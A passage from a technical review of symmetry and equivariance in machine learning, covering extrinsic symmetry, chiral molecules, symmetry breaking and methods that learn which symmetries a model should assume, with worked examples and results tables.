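In all these cases, held-out data would have revealed the mistake because it contains the conflicting inputs. With extrinsic equivariance, no orbit contains two conflicting inputs from the data distribution, so the lower bound on the error is zero even if the symmetry is false everywhere outside the distribution's support.

Suppose the training inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and the label is 1 when x exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. A designer believes the sign of x doesn't matter and uses a model that gives the same output for x and −x, for instance one that receives only |x|. The model learns to output 1 when |x| exceeds 1, and it achieves 100 per cent accuracy on held-out inputs between 0 and 2.

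Two different tasks fit this description. In one, the label depends only on |x|. In the other, every negative input has the label 0. Both tasks produce the same training and held-out data and differ only for inputs between −2 and 0. On those inputs, we can also compare a model without the symmetry that learned a single threshold at 1.

| True labels on negative inputs | Symmetric model, −2 to 0 | Single threshold, −2 to 0 |
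|---|---|---|
| 1 below −1, otherwise 0 | 100% | 50% |
| All 0 | 50% | 100% |

The symmetric model is wrong in the second task whenever x is below −1, which is half of the new range. A million more examples between 0 and 2 wouldn't reveal this, because the two tasks agree there. Dropping the symmetry isn't safer, since the threshold model fails just as badly in the first task.

A few labelled inputs from the new range can quickly show whether the assumed symmetry holds. In the second task, the symmetric model is wrong on half of the inputs between −2 and 0, so the chance that it gets ten uniformly drawn inputs right is only 1 in 1,024. Without these labels, the designer has to rely on knowing why the sign shouldn't matter.

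*Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) reports an experiment that corresponds to the first task. A model with a built-in reflection symmetry was trained only on positive inputs. The symmetry improved its predictions for negative inputs without worsening those for positive inputs, because the true relation was symmetric. In two further tests, the symmetry was false for inputs that occurred in the data. The errors grew gradually with the size of the violation and stayed concentrated where the symmetry failed. When the two sides differed only in the amount of noise, the predicted averages remained valid and the errors were mainly in the prediction intervals.

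If a dataset strongly favours some poses over others, much of the assumed symmetry is extrinsic. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) found this preference to be strong in every benchmark it examined, but augmentation clearly lowered test performance on only one, the 3D-object dataset ModelNet40.

### Extrinsic symmetry on familiar inputs

The symmetry also affects how a network learns the inputs that do occur, and an extrinsic symmetry can help. Wang and colleagues (2022) showed networks two pictures of three coloured ducks. All the ducks in the second picture had turned by the same multiple of 45 degrees, and the network had to predict the angle. Rotating the picture is the same as rotating the ducks only when the camera is directly overhead. When the camera is tilted, a rotated picture looks unlike any the camera would take.

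The rotation-symmetric network nevertheless beat an ordinary one under every such distortion, most clearly with small training sets. Adding rotated pictures to the ordinary network's training data made it almost as good. The researchers also made the symmetry incorrect instead of extrinsic by reversing the direction of the turn in the label whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Rotating the scene changes which duck is on the left, so half of each orbit has a reversed label. Reversal makes no difference for two of the eight possible turns, 0 and 180 degrees, but for the other six the symmetric network can be right only half the time. This limits its accuracy to 2/8 + 6/8 × 1/2, or 62.5 per cent. The symmetric network matched this limit, and the ordinary network did better.

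The same was true in five simulated robot tasks, such as picking up a block or opening a drawer, in which a fixed camera viewed the table at an angle. A learning method with rotations and reflections of the image built in outperformed every method it was compared with. Tilting the camera further reduced its performance, especially as the camera's angle above the table fell from 30 to 15 degrees, while the ordinary network's performance stayed about the same in most tasks. The symmetric version also learned faster on all seven standard control problems tested, even though their patterned floor and background aren't symmetric. But when the environment reflected the camera image at random without reflecting the correct action, the symmetric method hardly learned at all.

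In the successful cases, the assumed symmetry was close to a true one. If the objects on a table turn, the robot's action should turn with them, and rotating the image only approximates this. The test images came from the same camera as the training images, so the gains are in learning speed and accuracy on familiar inputs.

Extrinsic symmetry can also make a familiar task harder. For example, a linear classifier can separate the points (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) from (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1) by the sign of the third coordinate. If the classifier must be invariant when that sign flips, its weight on the third coordinate has to be zero. It can then use only the first two coordinates, which place the points at the corners of a square with each class on one diagonal, and no straight line classifies more than three of them correctly. The flip never maps a point to one with a different label, so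 a flexible invariant network could fit these points, but it would have to learn a more complicated rule.

The 2023 paper tests this problem on a robot that had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Its network was built to mirror its action when the image was mirrored, so it couldn't tell left from right by position. The researchers coloured the two sides of the workspace with different sets of grey shades. The mirror image of a scene therefore never appeared in the data, which made the symmetry extrinsic. In principle the network could use the shades to identify the sides, but it succeeded in 71.5 per cent of trials, compared with 99.5 per cent for an ordinary network.

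### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

A network can have a symmetry that its designers didn't intend. For example, designers who give a molecular model only the distances between atoms usually want rotation invariance, but they also get reflection invariance.

This matters for a molecule in which a carbon atom has four different groups attached. Such a molecule has two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and no rotation turns one into the other. *Field-based Molecule Generation* (Dumitrescu, Korpela and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 27 per cent of the molecules in GEOM, a popular dataset of drug-like molecules, contain such an atom. One form of ibuprofen relieves pain much better than the other, and one form of thalidomide is toxic.

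A distance-based model gives the same output for a molecule and its mirror image. This is correct for the energy of an isolated molecule, which is the same for both forms. It is wrong for drug effects, which can differ between the forms because the proteins that drugs bind to are chiral. If the data contain both forms with different effects, the equivariance is incorrect and the model will make errors on those data. If the data contain only one form of each drug, the equivariance is extrinsic, meaning that it maps the data to inputs outside their distribution. The model then predicts the same effect for the untested mirror image, and testing on held-out drugs won't reveal the mistake if they are also in the tested form.

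If a network that generates molecules treats a molecule and its mirror image alike, it can't learn that one form is more common in the data than the other.

A network that carries vectors through its layers still has reflection symmetry if the layers only add vectors, scale them and take inner products, because reflecting the input reflects the vectors and leaves the inner products unchanged. To tell mirror images apart, the network needs a quantity that changes under reflection but not under rotation. The simplest is the signed volume a·(b × c) of three bond vectors from the same atom. For bonds (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) it is 1. Reversing the sign of the first coordinate makes it −1 and leaves every distance unchanged.

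Dumitrescu and colleagues instead gave up most of the symmetry. They represent each atom as a smooth blob on a three-dimensional grid and process the grid with a convolutional network, which has only shift symmetry. To limit the variety of poses, they first rotate each molecule into a standard orientation, using the axes along which its atoms spread most. This step needs care because the axes have no natural sign, and flipping one mirrors the molecule. In a simplified test, the model reproduced the proportions of the two forms in the data. They also found that dropping rotation symmetry was not enough to solve the problem for networks that work on lists of atom positions.

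### One input with several right answers

Sometimes the symmetry is true of the task and still prevents the network from giving a useful answer. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, use the energy curve

U(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 1 = (x² − 1)²

which has two equally low points, at x = 1 and x = −1. The task is to take the curve as input and output a point of lowest energy. Replacing x with −x leaves the curve unchanged, so by the stabilizer condition the output must also be unchanged, and the only number that equals its own negative is 0. There U is 1, the top of the hill between the two valleys. An equivariant network returns the average of the two right answers, and it is wrong.

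Physicists distinguish two ways a symmetric input can lead to a less symmetric outcome. In explicit symmetry breaking, the laws themselves are asymmetric, for example because of an unrecorded electric field. In spontaneous symmetry breaking, the laws are symmetric but each individual outcome is not. A hot magnet that cools without an external field ends up magnetized in some direction, but every direction is equally likely, so the set of possible outcomes still has the full symmetry.

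If a symmetry is explicitly broken, it does not hold exactly, and the network needs a way to depart from it. One method starts with a symmetric network and lets training loosen the constraint. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) gives each transformation its own weight, with all weights equal at the start. After training to turn a square into a rectangle, the network was no longer symmetric under quarter turns but was still symmetric under half turns, which leave both shapes unchanged.

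Loosening the symmetry constraint doesn't help when the symmetry breaking is spontaneous. If 1 and −1 are correct equally often for the same input in the training data, even a network with no built-in symmetry learns to output 0, because 0 has the smallest average squared error. If the data always give 1, a loosened network can learn to output 1, but this preference isn't part of the task, and the network may behave wrongly on transformed inputs.

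Xie and Smidt keep the network equivariant and give it a second input b, drawn at random from what they call a symmetry-breaking set. For the energy curve, the set is {+1, −1}, and reflection swaps its members. Reflecting both inputs turns (U, +1) into (U, −1), so the network's outputs for these two pairs must be negatives of each other. If it learns from one training example to output 1 for b = +1, it will also output −1 for b = −1. Together, the outputs for all members of the set have the same symmetry as the input.

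The set must meet two conditions. First, no symmetry of the input, apart from doing nothing, may leave any member unchanged, or that member would fail to break the symmetry. Second, when a transformation from the larger group is applied to the input, the set must transform in the same way. For example, if the task is to pick one of the six corners of a triangular prism standing on one end, each member of a natural set pairs an arrow pointing towards a corner of the triangle with one pointing up or down. Turning the prism by 180 degrees about its vertical axis does not change its symmetries, so a rule that depends only on the symmetries gives the same arrows, but the horizontal ones now point at the middles of the sides.

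To be equivariant, a symmetry-breaking set must stay the same under every transformation that leaves the input's symmetry group unchanged. Smaller sets use the data better because each example covers a larger share of the possible choices. Xie and Smidt show that finding the smallest set is a known type of problem in group theory, and they tabulate the solutions for the symmetry groups of finite objects. Their method assumes that a program can detect the symmetries of the inputs and outputs. The training objective must also accept any of the equally good answers, which they treat as a separate problem.

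The effect of an extra input depends on how it enters the network. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) distinguishes methods that produce a less symmetric output with an equivariant network from those that break the network's own equivariance. If b reverses sign under reflection, as in Xie and Smidt's method, the network stays equivariant as a function of both inputs. Feeding an atom's coordinates to a rotation-equivariant layer as plain numbers breaks the network's equivariance. The layer is designed for plain numbers that stay the same under rotation, but the coordinates change when the molecule turns, so the output no longer turns with it.

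## Can a model learn from data which symmetry to assume?

In most of the experiments so far, designers chose the symmetry, and some chose wrongly. Several methods instead try to infer it from the training data. All of them are limited because data that cover only one part of an orbit fit a symmetry and its opposite equally well, as the (A, B) example showed. Training data can provide evidence against a symmetry only where they include both an input and a transformed version of it, or inputs close to these. For the rest of a partly seen orbit, a method needs a rule that doesn't come from the data, and the methods differ mainly in this rule.

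### Widening the range until the loss rises

Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, propose a method called Augerino, which learns how far to augment. For rotations, it learns one number, θ. In each training step it turns an image by a random angle between −θ and θ, keeps the label, and runs the network on the result. To make a prediction, it averages the network's outputs over several random angles from the same range. Each random angle is θ times a random number ε between −1 and 1, so training can adjust θ by following the slope of the loss, just as it adjusts the weights. The loss is

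average of ℓ( f(x turned by θε), label ) − λθ²

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on one image and λ is a small positive number. The second term rewards a wide range. Without it, nothing would favour invariance, because the ordinary loss hardly changes with θ as long as the turned images can keep their labels. With it, θ grows until the ordinary loss starts to rise. Even a weak reward is enough for this, and values of λ from 0.01 to 0.1 gave similar results. The full method learns six ranges in the same way, for shifts in two directions, rotation, stretching in two directions and shearing.

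One test used pictures of two video-game characters, Mario and Iggy, each rotated to within 45 degrees of upright or upside down. The label named the character and whether it was the right way up. A fully rotation-invariant network can't do this task. Augerino learned a range of rotations close to 45 degrees either way, because with a wider range the same picture would occur with two different labels. For example, a Mario at 45 degrees is labeled upright and one at 135 degrees is labeled upside down, but turning each 45 degrees towards the other leaves both lying on their side at 90 degrees.

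No training picture showed a character between 45 and 135 degrees, so the data don't determine where "the right way up" ends. The reward widens both classes equally, so they meet halfway, at 90 degrees, where the designers had put the border. If they had put it at 70 degrees, the training data would have been the same and Augerino would still have learned a border at 90.

The same reasoning suggests that θ could grow to about 90 degrees on upright handwritten digits before the loss rose, because a 6 rotated 90 degrees one way looks like a 9 rotated 90 degrees the other way. If the dataset contained only 3s and 4s, θ could grow to the full circle, provided that the network could fit the rotated images. The range for a 4 would then depend on whether the dataset also contained 6s and 9s. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) removes part of this dependence by learning a separate distribution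 of augmentations for each class.

In two further tests, the data contained enough rotated images to show whether the model should be invariant to rotation. On digits turned to every angle, Augerino learned invariance to all rotations and reached 98.9 per cent accuracy. On photographs of faces, where the label was the rotation angle, it learned no invariance. Mouli and Ribeiro point out that Benton and colleagues validated the method only on interpolation, so these results are little evidence of how it handles poses that never occur in training.

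*Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) replaces the reward with a constraint on training. It requires invariance only on average over the data distribution, on the grounds that requiring it at every possible input may be too conservative. The constraint therefore doesn't apply to orbits with no member in the data.

### Choosing the symmetry that makes the labels most probable

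Another criterion, from Bayesian statistics, is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the training labels before any fitting, averaged over its prior distribution of weights. A symmetric model allows fewer labellings, so it assigns more probability to each one it allows.

An input x and its transformed copy g·x can each have label 0 or 1. A model without the symmetry might give probability 1/4 to each of the four labellings, while a symmetric model gives 1/2 to (0, 0), 1/2 to (1, 1), and 0 to the other two. If the data contain both inputs with the same label, the symmetric model gives those labels twice the probability that the other model does, and with ten such pairs the ratio is 1,024. A single pair with different labels rules out the symmetric model. If the data contain only x, both models give its label probability 1/2, so the data favour neither model,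 even with a million inputs that each appear without their transformed copy.

So in this simple case the marginal likelihood does not favor any assumption about unseen poses, and the choice depends on the designer's prior preference. Real networks give similar outputs for similar inputs, so assuming a symmetry can also change the probability of upright images' labels. Any resulting difference in marginal likelihood comes from similarities among upright images, which are weak evidence about what happens when the images are rotated.

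Benton and colleagues credit van der Wilk and colleagues with using this criterion in 2018 to learn invariances in kernel methods. For neural networks, the marginal likelihood usually takes too much computation to evaluate, so later work approximates it. *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning* (2021) maximises a lower bound on it. The method learns ranges of transformations, where a rotation range of ±180 degrees with all other ranges at zero corresponds to full rotation invariance. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022) estimate the marginal likelihood of deep networks during training, without validation data, in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*. They report that their method recovers invariances present in the data and improves generalisation on image datasets.

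Evidence for a symmetry can also come from other tasks. Mouli and Ribeiro cite a method by Zhou, Knowles and Finn (2021) that learns symmetries shared by several tasks. If objects in some tasks appear in every pose, the method can learn from those tasks that turning an object doesn't matter and apply this to a task that has only upright objects. Its predictions for the unseen poses are then based on the assumption that the new task resembles the old ones. Perin and Deny's networks had the same kind of evidence, from nine digits in every pose, but nothing in their training made them apply it to the tenth.

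### An unconstrained path beside the symmetric one

A relaxed layer adds the outputs of two paths, one that respects the symmetry and one that is unconstrained. A penalty discourages use of the unconstrained path. The data can outweigh this penalty where they include transformed inputs, but elsewhere only the penalty determines how much the layer uses the unconstrained path.

Consider a model with two inputs and a possible symmetry under swapping them:

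output = a(x₁ + x₂) + b(x₁ − x₂), with penalty λb²

The first term respects the swap and the second breaks it. Suppose the only training input is (1, 0), with the correct output 3. Any a and b with a + b = 3 fit this example. The penalty gives b = 0 and a = 3, however small λ is, so the model also predicts 3 for (0, 1). An ordinary penalty on both a and b would give 1.5 for each, and the prediction for (0, 1) would be 0. Training from a = b = 0 without a penalty also ends at 1.5 each, because a and b receive the same updates. A model that starts symmetric therefore doesn't always stay symmetric.

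If the training data also include the input (0, 1) with the correct output 1, which contradicts the symmetry, the exact fit is a = 2 and b = 1. With n examples of each input and squared error, the penalized fit keeps a = 2 and sets b = 2n/(2n + λ). For λ = 0.5 and n = 1, b is 0.8 and the predictions are 2.8 and 1.2. With 100 examples of each, b is 0.998. More data therefore correct a false symmetry only when both poses occur, since b would stay at zero even with a million copies of (1, 0) alone.

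Since b applies to every input, a violation in one orbit also changes the predictions in others. After learning b = 1, the model predicts 15 for (5, 0) and 5 for (0, 5), whether or not the symmetry is broken there.

### Every listed symmetry unless the data contradict it

Mouli and Ribeiro's method also builds on such a split, but it starts with a list of known groups and penalizes giving up any of their symmetries. They justify this by assuming that data collection is what they call economical, meaning that people vary only what affects the label. Someone assembling a set of photographs, for example, includes varied subjects and conditions but doesn't bother to include every orientation. If the assumption holds, the absence of rotated photographs is evidence that rotation doesn't affect the label.

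The assumption can fail when the data lack some variation for another reason, for example because a manufacturer sells only one mirror-image form of a drug.

To build a layer, Mouli and Ribeiro split the space of possible weights according to which symmetries the weights respect. Their worked example is a filter for a 3 × 3 patch of a colour image, which has 27 weights. The two symmetry groups are the quarter turns and the reorderings of the three colour channels. Quarter turns fix the centre of the patch, cycle the four corners and cycle the four edge positions, so a rotation-invariant filter has 3 free numbers per channel, or 9 in total. A filter that ignores channel order has the same 9 weights in every channel, and one that respects both symmetries has 3 free numbers. Removing these 3 from each set of 9 leaves 6 for rotation alone and 6 for channel order alone.

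| Part of the weight space | Independent directions |
|---|---|
| Invariant to quarter turns and channel order | 3 |
| Invariant to quarter turns only | 6 |
| Invariant to channel order only | 6 |
| Invariant to neither | 12 |

A neuron's weights are the sum of its components in the four parts. The neuron can still represent any filter and has as many parameters as an ordinary one. Whether it is invariant depends on which components are zero.

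The penalty is computed from the least invariant part in use. It equals the number of parts that respect more symmetries than this one, whether or not the neurons use them, plus the number of parts in use at the same level. With only the first part in use, the penalty is 1. Adding one of the two middle parts raises it to 2, and adding both raises it to 3. Any use of the last part makes it 4. The penalty depends on which symmetries the layer breaks, not on the size of the weights that break them. Gradient descent can't minimize a count directly, so training uses a smooth approximation.

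The total loss is the ordinary training loss plus λ times the penalty. Mouli and Ribeiro choose the largest λ whose accuracy on held-out training data is within 5 per cent of the best. Held-out accuracy alone isn't enough to choose λ. In one task, raising λ from 0 to 10 lowered held-out accuracy from 99.9 to 99.0 per cent but raised accuracy on transformed images from 49.5 to 94.9 per cent.

### Twelve tests outside the training data

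Unlike the tests of Augerino, Mouli and Ribeiro's used test inputs outside the support of the training data. Their eight image tasks started with upright red digits and used three groups of transformations: quarter turns, vertical flips and reorderings of the colour channels. The network had to predict the digit and whichever transformations mattered in that task. For example, when turns and flips didn't matter, the training images were upright digits in different colours, and the label was the digit and its colour. The test images were also turned and flipped. Four of the tasks used only 3s and 4s, which don't become other digits when turned or flipped.

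The other four tasks used lists of ten whole numbers from 1 to 99, with all 45 swaps of two positions as the groups. In three of them, the training lists were sorted and the test lists were shuffled in ways that don't change the answer. The fourth task's answer depended on the full order, so its training lists came in every order.

| Task | Ordinary network (%) | Invariant to the whole list (%) | Mouli and Ribeiro's method (%) |
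|---|---|---|---|
| 3s and 4s: everything matters | 96 | 16 | 94 |
| 3s and 4s: colour doesn't matter | 15 | 50 | 94 |
| 3s and 4s: turns and flips don't matter | 55 | 32 | 96 |
| 3s and 4s: none of the three matters | 50 | 97 | 95 |
| All digits: everything matters | 89 | 16 | 91 |
| All digits: colour doesn't matter | 5 | 48 | 89 |
| All digits: turns and flips don't matter | 26 | 44 | 63 |
| All digits: none of the three matters | 11 | 68 | 65 |
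| Lists: how many entries come before the first below 20 | 100 | 23 | 96 |
| Lists: even-position entries minus odd-position entries | 1 | 1 | 72 |
| Lists: sum of all entries except the first | 12 | 11 | 42 |
| Lists: sum of all entries | 20 | 100 | 100 |

For lists, the ordinary network is a transformer and the second column gives the best of three order-independent designs. Ordinary networks did well only when everything mattered, because the test data then came from the same distribution as the training data. Fully invariant networks did best when nothing on the list mattered, and otherwise discarded information they needed. Only Mouli and Ribeiro's method did reasonably well in most intermediate cases, although their claim of high accuracy across all tasks is overstated. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are ±19 points for the 42 per cent figure and ±27 points for the 72 per cent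 figure.

Part of the weakness comes from the rule for choosing λ. For the sum without the first entry, validation accuracy was 100 per cent with λ = 2 and 98 per cent with λ = 10, so the rule took 10. Accuracy on shuffled lists was 78 per cent with λ = 2 and 42 per cent with λ = 10, though both varied widely between runs. The 5 per cent allowance also lets the rule keep a symmetry that the data contradict for a few inputs. When the task used all ten digits and none of the three groups mattered, the chosen λ lowered validation accuracy from 99.2 to 97.8 per cent. Upright 6s and 9s probably account for some of this loss, because rotating one makes it look like the other.

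The penalty also misses some symmetries. For lists, the weights satisfy a further symmetry if two of them are equal, but the penalty only counts which parts are in use and doesn't check for equality. The task with even and odd positions depends on such equalities, which may explain some of the variation on that task.

The order in which transformations act also matters. Suppose a feature adds up the pixels in the middle row of an image to tell whether a rod is upright or flat. Shifting the image sideways, with wraparound, never changes the sum. But a sideways shift made before a quarter turn becomes a vertical shift, which moves a flat rod off the middle row and changes the sum. In a similar test, a network exactly invariant to horizontal shifts correctly identified the orientation of every training image, but of only 75 per cent of test images that had been shifted before turning.

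The guarantee therefore holds only if turning an image, shifting it and turning it back has the same effect as some shift in the group. Horizontal shifts alone do not meet this condition, but horizontal and vertical shifts together do for quarter turns.

### Searching a large group for the true symmetry

Mouli and Ribeiro's method works from a list of separate groups. In *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026) start with one large finite group and look for the subgroup, a smaller group inside it, that the target function respects. Trying every subgroup quickly becomes impractical. For example, six independent symmetries, each either applied or not, form a group of 64 transformations with 2,825 subgroups.

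Their algorithm tests single transformations instead. It draws a transformation g at random and fits two functions to the training data, one without constraints and one that g must leave unchanged. If g leaves the target unchanged, the constraint removes only noise. If it doesn't, the constraint also removes part of the target, which raises the error on held-out data. The algorithm keeps g unless the constrained function's held-out error is higher by more than a small threshold. After enough draws, the kept transformations generate the whole subgroup with high probability, and a final fit enforces all of them exactly.

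Suppose the large group consists of the 12 rotations by multiples of 30 degrees, and the target is symmetric only under multiples of 90 degrees. A random draw from the group is one of the target's symmetries a third of the time. The rotations by 90 and 270 degrees each generate the other three symmetries, but the rotation by 180 degrees doesn't. With 20 draws, the chance of getting neither the 90-degree nor the 270-degree rotation is (5/6)²⁰, or about 3 per cent.

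Soleymani and colleagues prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, and that for finite-dimensional classes of functions its error falls at the best possible rate, as if the symmetry had been known from the start. The proof has four main requirements:

- The inputs are spread evenly over the whole domain, though the results extend to other distributions with bounded density.
- The reference group is finite and known in advance.
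- The true symmetry group contains at least a fixed fraction of the reference group. The smaller this fraction, the more draws the algorithm needs.
- The target is a random draw from the functions with the true symmetry, so that it doesn't nearly respect a larger group by coincidence.

The first requirement, that the inputs cover the whole domain, removes the obstacle described at the start of this section. Transformed versions of the inputs then occur too, so held-out data can show whether a symmetry holds. The learner needs fewer examples as a result, but the theorem gives no guarantee about inputs outside the training distribution. On photographs that were all upright, the fits with and without the rotation constraint could have equal error. The algorithm would then keep rotation as a symmetry, because it rejects a transformation only when the error rises. The paper reports no experiments.

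### Symmetries of the inputs themselves

In *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, Efe and Ozakin (2026) look for a symmetry without labels. They assume that each observation is a scrambled version of a signal whose statistics are the same everywhere and in which nearby points are correlated. In one test, they shuffled the bits that encode the pixels of handwritten digits, using the same unknown order for every image. Their method learned a hidden shift operation and a filter that together recovered the digits, up to a mirror image.

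The training has three objectives. The first makes the statistics of the output the same after a shift by one step. The second makes the values at different positions as independent as possible, which keeps the filter narrow. The third prevents the output from collapsing to something uninformative. Efe and Ozakin also applied the method to recordings of brain activity, each with 110 firing rates. The method found a hidden rotation that tracked the orientation of the visual stimulus, apart from a constant offset.

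This kind of symmetry belongs to the distribution of inputs and may differ from the symmetry of the labels. A collection of photographs turned to random angles over the full circle is symmetric under rotation, even if the task is to name the angle. A collection of upright photographs is not, although the names of the objects in them stay the same when the photographs are turned. A method that uses only the inputs would not detect the symmetry of the names, which is needed to extrapolate to turned photographs.

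Most existing designs assume that the symmetry group is known, as *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) notes. This is partly why researchers are still working on methods that discover symmetries. They often test these methods on artificial data. For example, *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) uses synthetic datasets and simulated physical systems whose symmetries are known exactly. It cautions that conclusions from real data should allow for measurement noise and mistaken modelling assumptions.
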